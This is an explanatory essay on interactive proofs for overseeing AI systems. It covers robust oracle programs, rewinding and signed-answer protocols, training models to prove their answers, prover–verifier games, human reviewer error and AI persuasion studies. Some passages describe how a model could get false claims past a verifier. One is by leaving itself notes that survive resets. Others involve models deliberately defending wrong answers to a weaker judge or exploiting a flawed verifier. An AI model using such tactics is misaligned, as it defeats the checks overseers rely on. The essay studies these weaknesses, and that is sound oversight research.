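Suppose an argument has 100 steps, all of which must hold, and the estimator can determine that one is false but not which. It can give each step a probability of 99 per cent. If the steps were independent, the whole argument would have a probability of about 37 per cent. If a dishonest prover can't find the false step either, it can't pick out an estimate that is clearly wrong. This is roughly why the honest side no longer needs much more computing power than its opponent.

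The difficulty now falls on honest provers. Even if all 100 steps are true, the estimator can still assign each a probability of 99 per cent, and showing that one step is certain raises that step's estimate by only one point. The guarantee therefore holds only under a stability assumption, which requires that the argument's conclusion not change when the estimates change slightly. A long argument that depends on every step is unlikely to meet this requirement, but one with several independent lines of support may.

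### Sampling when no single verdict matters

Chen and her co-authors restrict the computation so that they don't need an honest opponent. They call a program ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. If the program chooses its questions based on earlier answers, one wrong answer can change the questions that follow. Only wrong answers count toward ε, not changed questions, so an ε-robust program must give the same output even when wrong answers within that limit change its questions.

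Their shortest protocol builds on Kilian's. The prover runs the program, lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the verifier the root of a hash tree over the list. It then proves that the program gives the claimed output if the oracle's answers are the ones listed. The verifier picks entries at random, has the prover open them, and asks the oracle those questions directly.

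Suppose the output changes only if more than 1 per cent of the answers are wrong. If the claimed output is false, more than 1 per cent of the listed answers must be wrong, so the probability that 460 random checks find no wrong answer is below 0.99^460, or about 1 per cent. The number of checks is the same whether the list has ten thousand answers or a billion.

Chen and colleagues also give a version that is sound against provers with unlimited computing power. It needs more questions when the program asks in several stages, each depending on the last, and part of the verifier's work still grows with the number of questions. With a million questions and ε = 0.01, that part takes at least on the order of 10,000 steps times the depth of the computation.

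The contract program isn't robust, since one bad clause changes its output. The company could settle for a weaker claim, such as "at least 95 per cent of the clauses are sound". If the true figure is 97 per cent, this claim stays true even if 1 per cent of the answers change, and 460 verdicts are enough. But the contract may then contain 90 bad clauses. If the true figure is 95.2 per cent, the claim is still true, but changing 1 per cent of the answers could make it false, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

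Chen and her co-authors defend the restriction by arguing that people make mistakes anyway, so an output that depends on a single human answer doesn't mean much. They suggest making programs robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority. This protects against an occasional mistake, but it can't make the contract program robust. However many people judge each clause, reversing about half of the verdicts on one clause changes the output, and that is only about one in 6,000 of all the verdicts. The number of checks needed is therefore still proportional to the number of clauses, as the bound of 1,000 questions suggests.

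### Resetting the prover

The rewinding method of Guan and colleagues also relies on robustness, but it resets the model between questions instead of using a hash tree. The model prepares an encoded record of the computation, and the verifier asks for one entry at a time. The verifier uses some entries to check that the record describes a valid run, and compares a random sample of the recorded verdicts with the oracle's own.

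In a test, the oracle was a small image classifier. Given six pixels of a handwritten digit, it was right about the digit 59.4 per cent of the time. The program queried the classifier on many sets of six pixels, checking each time for a particular digit, and took a majority vote of the answers. As the number of questions rose from 256 to 2^26, or about 67 million, the verifier's median number of questions stayed at about 76. This works because about 31 per cent of the answers had to change before the result of the vote did, and the probability that 76 random checks all miss that many errors is about 2^(−41).

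At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth of the time needed to run the program directly, while the prover took about 60 times as long. However, Guan and her co-authors had selected images for which the vote was robust. They also point out that the verifier could have estimated the majority without a prover by looking at about as many views itself. The protocol becomes useful when the program does something more complicated with the answers or chooses later questions in response to earlier ones, and the test did neither. The test therefore shows how long the method takes but doesn't show how often real tasks meet its conditions.

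A model could get a false claim accepted if it can leave itself a note that survives a reset, such as in a file or on a website. Suppose its record describes a valid run that relies on false verdicts. After a reset, the model can learn from its note that the verifier has finished checking the run and is now comparing verdicts with the oracle. It can then give the true verdicts, and both checks will succeed even though no single record could have passed both. The verifier has to block every such channel, which is hard if the model needs the web to do its work.

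### Secret data and signed answers

Sometimes the prover also wants to keep the data secret. A company may want to convince a partner that it has a molecule that passes 100 laboratory tests, without revealing the molecule. Here the laboratory is the oracle. In 1988 Ben-Or and his co-authors showed that everything provable is provable in zero knowledge. But Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) prove in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* that this is not true in general when the claim depends on an oracle.

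The thought experiment uses a table of random bits, with a row for each of the 2^100 possible descriptions of a molecule and a column for each of 100 tests. A 0 marks a pass and a 1 marks a failure. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros. About 37 per cent of such tables have no such row. Even when there is one, a verifier who checks a billion rows has less than a one in 10^20 chance of finding it, so the verifier can't discover it alone.

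Suppose a protocol could prove such claims without giving the secret away. Given a table with no all-zero row, a cheating prover can pick a row at random, pretend that it contains only zeros, and otherwise follow the honest prover's program. The verifier should almost always reject, because the claim is false. If the row really did contain only zeros, the honest prover would send exactly the same messages, and the verifier should almost always accept. The two tables differ only in this row, so the verifier can tell them apart only by looking at it. In the honest case, the verifier must therefore usually look up the secret row, which requires knowing which molecule to ask about.

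The proof doesn't assume that the verifier is fast, so giving it more time, within polynomial limits, wouldn't help. The proof also rules out a weaker kind of secrecy, in which the verifier may learn something about the molecule but not enough to identify one that passes. Debate doesn't help either. If both debaters know the molecule, the dishonest one can tell the verifier. If only one knows it, the argument above applies, with the opponent and the verifier together acting as the verifier. Robustness can reduce the number of tests the verifier has to repeat, but the verifier has to name the molecule to request even one test.

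Digital signatures remove the obstacle. Suppose the laboratory signs every result, and each signature covers both the question and the answer. The prover has the tests done, then proves in zero knowledge that it holds a molecule and a complete set of validly signed results showing that the molecule passes. This is an ordinary NP claim, because checking a signature takes only a public key and a fixed program. The verifier never has to contact the laboratory, and a prover could cheat only by forging a signature or breaking the argument's cryptography. Chiesa and colleagues show that the method works for every oracle computation if collision-resistant hash functions exist, and that the verifier's work stays small.

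The method works even for the contract in which every clause matters, and it requires neither an honest opponent nor robustness. But the verifier has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the signing key secret, and the signer sees all the questions. The method saves the verifier time but doesn't reduce the oracle's work. A laboratory or a database can sign thousands of results automatically, but the lawyer would have to read all 3,000 clauses before the prover could begin.

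## Language models as provers and people as verifiers

The earlier protocols specify exactly what an honest prover sends. A language model learns what to send from examples and feedback, so it may answer wrongly, or answer correctly and then fail to defend its answer. Soundness covers every prover, including unreliable ones, but it may fail if the verifier is unreliable, as both people and language models are.

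### Training a model to prove its answers

A student who knows that a model scores 90 per cent on algebra benchmarks still doesn't know whether its answer to his question is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by training a model to answer a question and then prove to a verifier that the answer is correct. The verifier is a fixed, handwritten program, proven to accept a wrong answer with probability at most s, its soundness error. A model's verifiability β is the probability that it gives an answer the verifier accepts, for a question drawn at random from a given source. The model must therefore be right on at least a fraction β − s of the questions.

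Suppose β is 96 per cent and s is one in 1,000. The model is then right at least 95.9 per cent of the time, and at most about one accepted answer in 24,000 is wrong. The student is also guaranteed that, however unusual his question, the verifier will reject a wrong answer with probability at least 99.9 per cent.

One of the two training methods, transcript learning, uses a stock of conversations that ended in acceptance. The model learns to predict each piece of the prover's messages from the question and everything said so far. Doubly-efficient proofs suit this method because their honest prover is fast enough to generate the conversations. If proofs are hard to find, the trainer can sometimes start with a proof and build the question from it. For example, the prime factors of p − 1 help to prove that p is prime, but finding them may be infeasible for a large p. The trainer can instead multiply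 some known primes together, add 1, and keep the result if it passes a primality test.

In the second method, reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model answers questions and the verifier program interrogates it, so training doesn't need a stock of conversations. When the verifier accepts, training makes the messages the model just sent more likely. Rejected conversations change nothing, so a model can't improve until the verifier accepts one of its answers. Amit and colleagues therefore suggest starting with transcript learning. They regard the now widespread practice of training language models on automatically checked rewards as an implementation of their second method.

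They tested the approach on greatest common divisors, which are easy to certify, as the equation for 1,071 and 462 showed. According to Papernotes' summary of the paper, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, a model trained on annotated transcripts reached a verifiability of 96 per cent. The experiment is evidence that a model can learn to prove its answers, but a user would gain nothing from this model because Euclid's method solves the same problem without error.

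Soundness doesn't depend on the training. Poor data or a tendency to deceive may lower β, so that the verifier rejects more often, but they can't raise s. Training a model against a sound verifier is therefore safe, no matter how long it continues. But if the verifier has a flaw, training rewards the model for finding it.

### When the verifier learns too

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a sound verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, give the example of deciding whether a program matches a description in ordinary language. One response is to train the verifier as well as the prover. In the prover–verifier games that Cem Anil and others introduced in 2021, both parties are neural networks. The prover sends one message and is trained to get the verifier to accept, while the verifier is trained to decide correctly.

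In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and others trained language models on this game over several rounds of reinforcement learning. The helpful prover became more accurate, and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also found the solutions easier to check. But pressure to write checkable solutions can make a model's answers worse, an effect known as the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates getting the answer right from making the solution easy to check. A fixed model chooses the answer, and the prover must write a solution that ends in that answer.

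Hammond and Adam-Day proved that the best strategies in the one-message game need not form a valid proof system. In their own game, the prover and verifier exchange several messages, and the scores depend on the verifier's worst error over all inputs. The verifier commits to a strategy first, and the prover picks its best reply. If a valid proof system exists, a pair of strategies is a valid interactive proof exactly when it is approximately the best the verifier can achieve in this game. But ordinary training reduces the average error on a set of examples, and that average can be low even if the verifier always fails on some inputs.

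Their first experiment used 10,000 small random graphs and a verifier too limited to recognise isomorphic graphs reliably on its own. With the new protocol, it learned to recognise them almost perfectly. The protocol let it pick a point in one graph and query the prover for the matching point in the other. The one-message game gave no improvement, since the verifier can't query the prover in that game.

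The second experiment used Python exercises and was harder. GPT-4o-mini took two correct solutions to each exercise and inserted a subtle bug into one, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o then acted as prover and GPT-4o-mini as verifier, and both trained for eight rounds on conversations in which the verifier had decided correctly. The verifier's accuracy was about 11 per cent higher than that of a verifier trained alone, whether it questioned one prover or two separate ones. To estimate the worst case, Hammond and Adam-Day ran ten conversations on each test program and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. The version with two provers had the fewest such programs. This measurement is useful, but ten conversations with one trained prover can't show how often a different prover might mislead the verifier.

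Researchers have also studied when a learned verifier can come with a guarantee. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) assumes a finite list of candidate verifiers. Given enough examples of correct reasoning, the learner obtains a sound verifier that rarely rejects other correct reasoning from the same source. The guarantee holds only if the list contains a suitable verifier, and nobody can supply such a list for arguments in ordinary language. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) studies verifiers that keep learning from feedback and counts wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected steps separately. It does not settle what happens if the people giving the feedback make mistakes.

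### One model questioning another

The prover and verifier don't need special training. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) had off-the-shelf models question each other about multiple-choice problems. The prover chooses an answer and supports it with three to five claims that can be checked separately. The verifier accepts the answer, rejects it, or challenges its weakest claim, for up to 12 rounds. The system reports an answer as reliable only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

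*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) uses GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a broader and harder collection of expert questions. It sorts the results by whether the prover's first answer was right. The last two columns show how many answers passed unchanged.

| Test | Prover / verifier | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted |
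|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 47 (15%) | 101 of 151 (67%) |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 2 of 45 (4%) | 83 of 153 (54%) |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 (38%) | 109 of 190 (57%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32%) | 24 of 96 (25%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (37%) | 158 of 215 (73%) |

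With the first pair on GPQA Diamond, 93.5 per cent of the accepted answers were right, compared with 51.1 per cent of the rest. Sedoc and colleagues report a different result for the same pair in their main experiment, where the system accepted 77 per cent of answers and 84.2 per cent of those were right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same verifier accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, so its approval was not evidence that an answer was right. It probably lacked the subject knowledge needed to identify weak claims.

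Repeating the conversation wouldn't reduce the 15 per cent in the table the way repeating an interactive proof reduces its soundness error. That figure is an average over 47 questions, and a verifier that accepts a wrong answer for lack of some fact will probably accept it again.

Zhang and colleagues also gave Sonnet the correct answers and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted 12 of 198 wrong answers. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could be due to chance. Both rates are lower than the 15 per cent at which Haiku accepted Sonnet's own mistakes. Those mistakes were probably on harder questions, where Haiku was also weak, whereas the deliberate errors covered the whole test.

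### One advocate or two

People using a chatbot usually hear from a single advocate, a setup researchers call consultancy and compare with debate. Experiments with weak judges test how well each setup works, without relying on the theorems' assumptions about the honest side.

In September 2024 Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael reported that a judge became more accurate when models were trained to win debates, but not when consultants were trained to be convincing. The debaters also learned to quote more evidence. Earlier that year Zachary Kenton and others had found that debate beat consultancy on several kinds of task, including some in which the judge's only disadvantage was being a weaker model, but that it helped only a little compared with letting the judge answer alone. As Hammond and Adam-Day note, one explanation Kenton's team suggested is that the models had not been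 trained to debate.

The clearest gains came when the advocates had read a text that the judge hadn't. Akbir Khan and others found in 2024 that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 60 to 88 per cent, and that of model judges from 48 to 76 per cent. In a 2023 study by Julian Michael and others, people played all the parts, and judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancies. The consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, and judges made many of their errors because a consultant had obscured the relevant evidence.

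Judges in these experiments can check a quotation more easily than a long chain of reasoning. Splitting the reasoning into steps doesn't always help. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which each person judged a single step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on the steps varied so much that the combined verdict was unreliable.

### How many checks should a person make?

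Zhang and colleagues include human mistakes in the soundness calculation. In their example, an organiser wants to know whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. She lists all J requirements in advance, such as that Lee's two sessions don't overlap. In each round she picks a requirement at random, asks the model for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. She rejects the schedule at the first failed check.

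Let c be the lowest probability with which she carries out a check correctly, whatever the model says. A schedule with a conflict then passes each round with probability at most

1 − c/J,

even if all her mistakes favour the model. For a true claim, let a be the lowest probability that the model answers adequately. A schedule without conflicts survives n rounds with probability at least (ac)^n.

With 50 requirements and an organiser who never makes a mistake, requiring 230 passed checks reduces the chance of accepting a bad schedule to 0.98^230, or 0.96 per cent. But if each check of a good schedule succeeds only 99 per cent of the time, only about 10 per cent of good schedules (0.99^230) pass all 230 checks.

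Random mistakes do far less harm to soundness. If she is 99 per cent reliable, one more check keeps false acceptance below 1 per cent. Even at 90 per cent reliability, with 231 checks she would accept at most 1.5 per cent of bad schedules, though she would also reject almost every good one.

Much of this loss occurs because she rejects a schedule after a single failed check. Suppose she repeats every failed check and rejects only if it fails again. If the failures are independent, 233 checks keep the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 1 per cent, and about 98 per cent of good schedules pass. If she instead checked each of the 50 requirements once, without repeating failed checks, she would miss a conflict at most 1 per cent of the time and pass about 61 per cent of good schedules.

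Zhang and colleagues choose the length of a review by limiting the probability of accepting a false claim to δ and the probability of rejecting a true one to γ. Each additional check makes both true and false claims less likely to pass, so δ sets the minimum number of checks and γ sets the maximum. In the example with 50 requirements, the original rule and 99 per cent reliability, a δ of 1 per cent requires at least 231 checks, but a γ of 20 per cent allows at most 22, so no length meets both limits.

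Checks that catch more errors can close this gap. To test whether a matrix C is the product of A and B, a reviewer can multiply both sides by a random list of zeros and ones, which exposes a wrong product at least half the time. Zhang and colleagues compare doing this check five times with multiplying the matrices directly, for a δ of 5 per cent and a γ of 10 per cent. With five checks, the reviewer accepts a wrong product at most 3.3 per cent of the time and a right one at least 91 per cent of the time. With only four, the reviewer would accept too many wrong products, and with six would reject too many right ones. Under direct multiplication, the reviewer could accept a wrong product up to 6.2 per cent of the time, which is too often. All of that error comes from the reviewer's own mistakes, since one long calculation gives them more to keep track of.

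These figures depend on an assumed formula for human reliability,

c = f(e, ξ) · exp(−ℓ/r(ξ)),

where e is the effort spent on a check, ξ is the reviewer's expertise and ℓ is the amount she must keep in mind. Both f and r rise with expertise, and f also rises with effort. Splitting a fixed amount of effort among more checks can therefore make each one less reliable. Nobody has measured these quantities for people reviewing a model's claims. If direct multiplication had half the assumed mental load, it would also meet both limits.

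The organiser can follow up suspicious answers instead of always drawing at random, but only the random draws count towards the guarantee. In an example with 100 requirements, 90 per cent reliability and a δ of 5 per cent, a review of only random draws needs 332 passed checks. If only one question in five is a random draw, the review needs 1,663.

The reliability c also has to hold for every requirement and every way the model might present the records. An average from a study of reviewers wouldn't establish that, because a model could give accurate answers in a form that makes mistakes more likely. Suppose the only conflict is that two sessions share a room, which the records call both "Hall B" and "the Annexe". If the organiser doesn't know these are the same room, her reliability on that requirement is 0, and she will miss the conflict however many times she draws that requirement.

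## Informal, empirical and value-laden claims

The conference organiser could list her 50 requirements before she asked the model anything, but nobody can write such a list for "this drug is safe", for three reasons. The claim is informal because "safe" has no exact meaning. It is empirical because whether the drug damages people's livers depends on the world. It is also value-laden because people have to judge how much liver damage is acceptable in exchange for fewer heart attacks. Solving one of these problems may not solve the others. For example, a laboratory can count damaged livers without settling how many are too many, and people can agree on a definition of "safe" without knowing what the drug does.

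### A lease that protects the tenant

A soundness bound applies only to an exact claim. Suppose an AI system drafts a three-year lease and claims, "This contract protects the tenant." Two exact versions of the claim are:

- Notice: in every course of events in which the tenant pays on time, at least 90 days pass between the landlord's notice and the day the tenant has to leave.
- Money: in every course of events, the tenant ends up with at least as much money as under the standard terms in the law.

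If ten different things can happen in each of the 36 months, there are 10^36 possible courses of events. In principle, the sum-check protocol could show that the number of exceptions to either statement is 0.

Suppose the law requires only 60 days' notice. A lease that copies the law word for word meets the money condition but not the notice condition. A lease that gives 90 days' notice but lets the landlord keep the deposit for no reason does the opposite. A proof of one statement therefore doesn't prove the other.

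It doesn't settle the original claim either. A lease can meet both conditions and still leave the tenant cold all winter, if neither the lease nor the law makes anyone responsible for repairing the boiler. Another lease might fail both conditions, by giving 80 days' notice and charging €10 too much for late payment, but require the landlord to find the tenant an equally good flat at the same rent. Many people would say that this second lease protects the tenant well.

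The obvious response is to add more conditions, such as one about repairs. But someone still has to judge that the longer list amounts to protecting the tenant, and that judgement is informal. Let s be the soundness error and m the probability that the formal statement is true although the informal claim is false. The chance that the lease passes the check and still fails the tenant is at most

s + m.

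If s is 2^(−100) and m is 5 per cent, the bound is 5 per cent, and extra rounds won't lower it. The 5 per cent is also somebody's opinion, because it doesn't come from a theorem. The estimate should be higher if the prover chose the formal statement, because the prover can look for one that is easy to prove. Misformalised theorems show that m isn't zero even in mathematics.

Some informal claims may be neither true nor false. Perhaps there is no fact about whether a lease with 75 days' notice protects the tenant, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald men from the rest. The parties can partly avoid this problem by requiring the verifier to accept clear successes and reject clear failures, and allowing either verdict in between. They then have to agree only on which cases are clear, say 90 days or more and 30 days or fewer. This is easier than agreeing on a single cutoff, but it still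 requires a judgement about what "protects" means.

### Samples that the verifier draws itself

An empirical claim can be exact. "Each of the million numbers in this lottery is equally likely to win" needs no interpretation, but calculation alone cannot show whether it is true, so the verifier has to look at some draws.

Chiesa and Gur (2017), in *Proofs of Proximity for Distribution Testing*, began the study of proofs for such claims. The verifier draws random samples from an unknown distribution over n outcomes. A prover that knows the distribution, and may lie, tries to convince the verifier that the distribution has some property. The verifier must reject if the distribution is far from every distribution with that property. Distance usually means total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

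Suppose a rigged lottery secretly uses only half of its million numbers. Each winning number looks ordinary, and the verifier can detect the fraud only from how often numbers repeat. Among 100 draws, the average number of matching pairs is 0.005 in a fair lottery and 0.01 in the rigged one, so the verifier will almost always see no match in either. With 1,000 draws, the averages are 0.5 and 1, and the difference starts to show. In general, testing the fairness of a lottery with n numbers takes on the order of √n draws.

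A prover can't reduce the number of draws needed to test whether a lottery is fair. If the lottery is fair, everyone knows the exact distribution, so the verifier could work out the honest prover's replies itself. A protocol that needed far fewer draws would therefore give a test that needed just as few without a prover, and no such test exists.

The opposite claim, that the lottery is far from fair, takes far fewer draws to prove. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, show that a constant number is enough, however many outcomes there are. The trick from the graph protocol makes this possible. In each round the verifier secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to send the prover a real winning number or one it picked at random. The prover has to say which it received.

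If the lottery uses only half the numbers, a prover that knows which half can answer "real" whenever the number could have won. It is right about every real number and about half of the others, or 75 per cent of the time. If the lottery is fair, no prover can tell the two kinds of number apart, so any prover is right only half the time. Suppose the verifier plays 100 rounds and accepts if at least 63 answers are right. It makes a mistake less than 1 per cent of the time in either case and uses about 50 real draws, whether the lottery has a million numbers or a trillion.

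Canonne and his co-authors imagine a buyer who wants to check, before paying for a dataset, that it isn't just noise. Their prover knows the whole distribution. In *Interactive proof systems for FARNESS*, Goldreich, Herman and Rothblum also allow for a prover that has only samples. If there are a million possible outcomes, a verifier with 100 samples then needs an honest prover with about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

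Hidden coins matter more here than in ordinary interactive proofs, where they add no power. Chiesa and Gur found a property that a verifier with hidden coins can test with a constant number of samples and one exchange with the prover, while testing without a prover takes roughly √n samples. If the verifier has to reveal its coins, the product of the number of samples and the number of bits exchanged must be at least on the order of the number of samples needed without a prover.

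Many other properties lie between these extremes. Without help, estimating how many different outcomes a distribution has takes on the order of N/log N samples, where N is the number of possible outcomes. Herman and Rothblum (2022), in *Verifying The Unseen*, reduced this to about √N for a verifier helped by an untrusted prover. Herman and Rothblum (2024), in *How to Verify Any (Reasonable) Distribution Property*, extended the saving to every property that a computer can decide in polynomial time from a full description of the distribution. The 2024 protocol is an argument that relies on hash functions. In both protocols the verifier draws its own samples, and Herman and Rothblum (2024) state that verification is impossible without any access to the distribution.

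The verifier's samples may be confidential, for instance if they are patients' records. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (2026) points out that the verifier can leak information about the samples through both its questions and its decision to accept or reject.

The samples also have to come from the population the claim is about. If a drug company chooses which patients the verifier examines, the error bound applies only to patients chosen that way. Even if a sample of last year's patients is drawn honestly, applying the result to next year's patients requires an assumption that no protocol checks.

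### Inspecting warheads and quantum systems

Sometimes a verifier's only trusted evidence about the world comes from a single object. Under a disarmament treaty, for example, a country may want to prove that it is dismantling a real warhead without revealing the design. Inspectors can make the informal claim "this is a warhead" exact by checking a few attributes, such as whether the object contains enough plutonium, or by checking that it matches a reference warhead. In *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2012) favour matching, because checking attributes misses some kinds of cheating and can't tell one type of warhead from another.

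*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) developed the method further. A source sends neutrons through the object into an array of detectors, where they leave bubbles that the inspector can count. The raw counts would reveal the design, so the host country hides them as follows.

1. The host secretly preloads two detector arrays with the negative of the reference warhead's image. If the reference lets 1,200 neutrons reach a certain detector, the host puts 3,800 bubbles in it beforehand, so that the total will be 5,000. It does the same for every detector.
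2. The inspector randomly chooses which array to use on the reference and which on the object under test.
3. After the neutrons have passed through both objects, the inspector reads the totals.

If the object matches, every detector shows about 5,000, apart from random variation, and the inspector learns nothing she couldn't have predicted. If the object is a fake, the preloaded counts don't fit it and a faint image appears. The host could preload one array to fit the fake, but half the time the inspector will put that array behind the reference and see an image there. Glaser (2015) puts the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five. The chance that a cheating host goes undetected for five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent.

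But every total is correct if the reference and the test object are identical fakes, so the inspector needs an independent reason to trust the reference. She might pick a warhead at random from a deployed missile, assuming that a country wouldn't arm its missiles with fakes, and then make sure that nobody swaps it between inspections. In *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated a practical system. Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging* reports a later experiment, led by Sébastien Philippe, that compared objects without revealing their structure.

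A scientific theory can also be hard to test because its predictions are too hard to calculate. Describing a quantum system of n particles with spin takes 2^n numbers, which for n = 500 is more than the estimated number of particles in the universe. A physicist therefore can't calculate what quantum mechanics predicts for such a system and compare it with the result. Aharonov and Vazirani (2012), in *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?*, propose interactive experiments in which the quantum system is the prover and the physicist is the verifier.

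Factoring is the simplest case. The physicist can't predict which factors a quantum computer will find for a large number, but she can check them by multiplying. For quantum computations in general, Aharonov, Michael Ben-Or and Elad Eban designed a protocol in which the physicist exchanges quantum bits with the machine and never holds more than three at a time. She has to trust that quantum mechanics describes those three, and that its general framework applies to the whole apparatus.

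Aharonov and Vazirani left open whether a physicist with no quantum equipment could do the same. In 2018 Urmila Mahadev showed that such a physicist can, using an argument that is sound if quantum computers can't solve certain equations with small random errors. If a machine fails the tests, either someone prepared it badly or quantum mechanics is wrong, and the tests don't show which. If it passes, the physicist has good evidence about that machine in those runs. To conclude that quantum mechanics holds for large systems everywhere, the physicist has to generalise from experiments in the usual way.

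### Whether a judge's verdicts are right

Chiesa and colleagues give the example of an AI system reporting that an employee is "fit to work at heights", a claim that depends on a physician's judgement of confidential medical records. If the physician signs her judgement, the employer can verify that it supports the report without seeing the records. Suppose she thinks the employee has a 1 in 2,000 chance of fainting on a ladder in the next year. That is a forecast, and results for many such employees could show whether her forecasts are accurate. Whether 1 in 2,000 is low enough is a value judgement, and the signature shows only that she made it. A protocol that is sound for every oracle stays sound even if the physician approves anybody who pays her, so a successful check is no evidence that she judges well.

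One reply is that nothing is missing, because suitable verdicts define what is right. On one version, the right answer is the one the judge would give if she knew all the facts and had thought them through. In 1952 Roderick Firth analysed moral claims in terms of roughly this kind of ideal observer, and John Rawls later described a process in which people adjust their principles and particular verdicts until the two agree. Such accounts explain how a judge can be wrong by her own standards, since she may hold a view she would give up on reflection.

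The verifier can question only the actual judge, and nobody today can check a prediction of what she would think after years of reflection. Her conclusion may also depend on the order in which she hears the arguments, and an AI system that supplies them could choose that order. Brainwashing changes verdicts too, so a defender of this view must say which changes count as reflection and which as damage, and that distinction is partly a value judgement.

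Another version defines the standard by combining many people's verdicts. A well-known calculation supports treating the majority as evidence of what is right, but not as the definition of it, because the calculation assumes that a right answer exists apart from the votes. If 101 independent judges are each right 60 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 98 per cent of the time, but it is wrong just as often if each judge is right only 40 per cent of the time.

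The result can also depend on how the verifier divides the question. Suppose three judges agree that a clause in a lease is fair exactly when the tenant understood it and had a real choice about accepting it.

| | Did the tenant understand? | Did the tenant have a choice? | Is the clause fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second judge | Yes | No | No |
| Third judge | No | Yes | No |
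| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A verifier concludes that the clause is fair if it asks for a majority verdict on each part, but unfair if it asks for one on the whole question. A prover that may choose how to split the question can therefore choose the answer. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no method of combining judgements always avoids such inconsistencies while also meeting a few modest conditions, such as treating all judges equally. There is also a moral objection to letting a majority decide what is fair, because majorities have approved of slavery and that didn't make its opponents wrong.

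People who believe moral facts exist independently of opinion will regard any set of verdicts as evidence whose quality is hard to measure. Those who think value judgements express attitudes may see nothing more to discover once the verdicts are known, but they still have to decide whose attitudes count, and whether to consult people as they are or as they would be after reflection. A protocol can enforce that decision once they have made it.

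### Persuasion without soundness

If reflection sets the standard, the arguments that people hear matter a great deal, and AI systems may supply many of them. Being convinced is evidence for a claim only if the same process would have been less likely to convince the listener of a false claim. The exact rule is

odds after = odds before × P(convinced if true) / P(convinced if false).

For an interactive proof with completeness 1 and soundness error 2^(−20), the probability of being convinced if the claim is true is at least a million times the probability of being convinced if it is false. If a speaker can convince half of all listeners of anything, true or false, this ratio is 1, and a listener learns nothing about whether the claim is true from being convinced.

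Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations to measure how persuasive AI systems are. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated. The human persuaders included world champion debaters, who had time to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

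| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control group, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems (average of the first two experiments) | 13.9 |

Among people who had opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the groups of human persuaders. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

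The AI systems' advantage seems to come from the number of claims they made, about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and were no more persuasive than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Listeners were also poor at noticing errors. The share of a speaker's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt that the speaker had lied or made things up.

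The experiments don't measure the fraction in the formula. The positions were about policy, where there may be no true answer, and the study compared persuaders who argued for the same positions, not for true and false ones. But accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, which suggests that for individual claims the fraction is not far above 1. The participants were also paid volunteers exchanging messages with strangers. Among those who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a verdict given right after such a conversation can settle a contract or an audit before the effect fades.

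### Proving that an AI system is safe

The claim "This AI system is safe" is informal, empirical and value-laden. Some researchers still want to prove it, because testing can't rule out that a system behaves well only while people are watching. *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) proposes using interactive proofs, in the hope that people could check the first generation of such systems and each generation could then check its more powerful successor.

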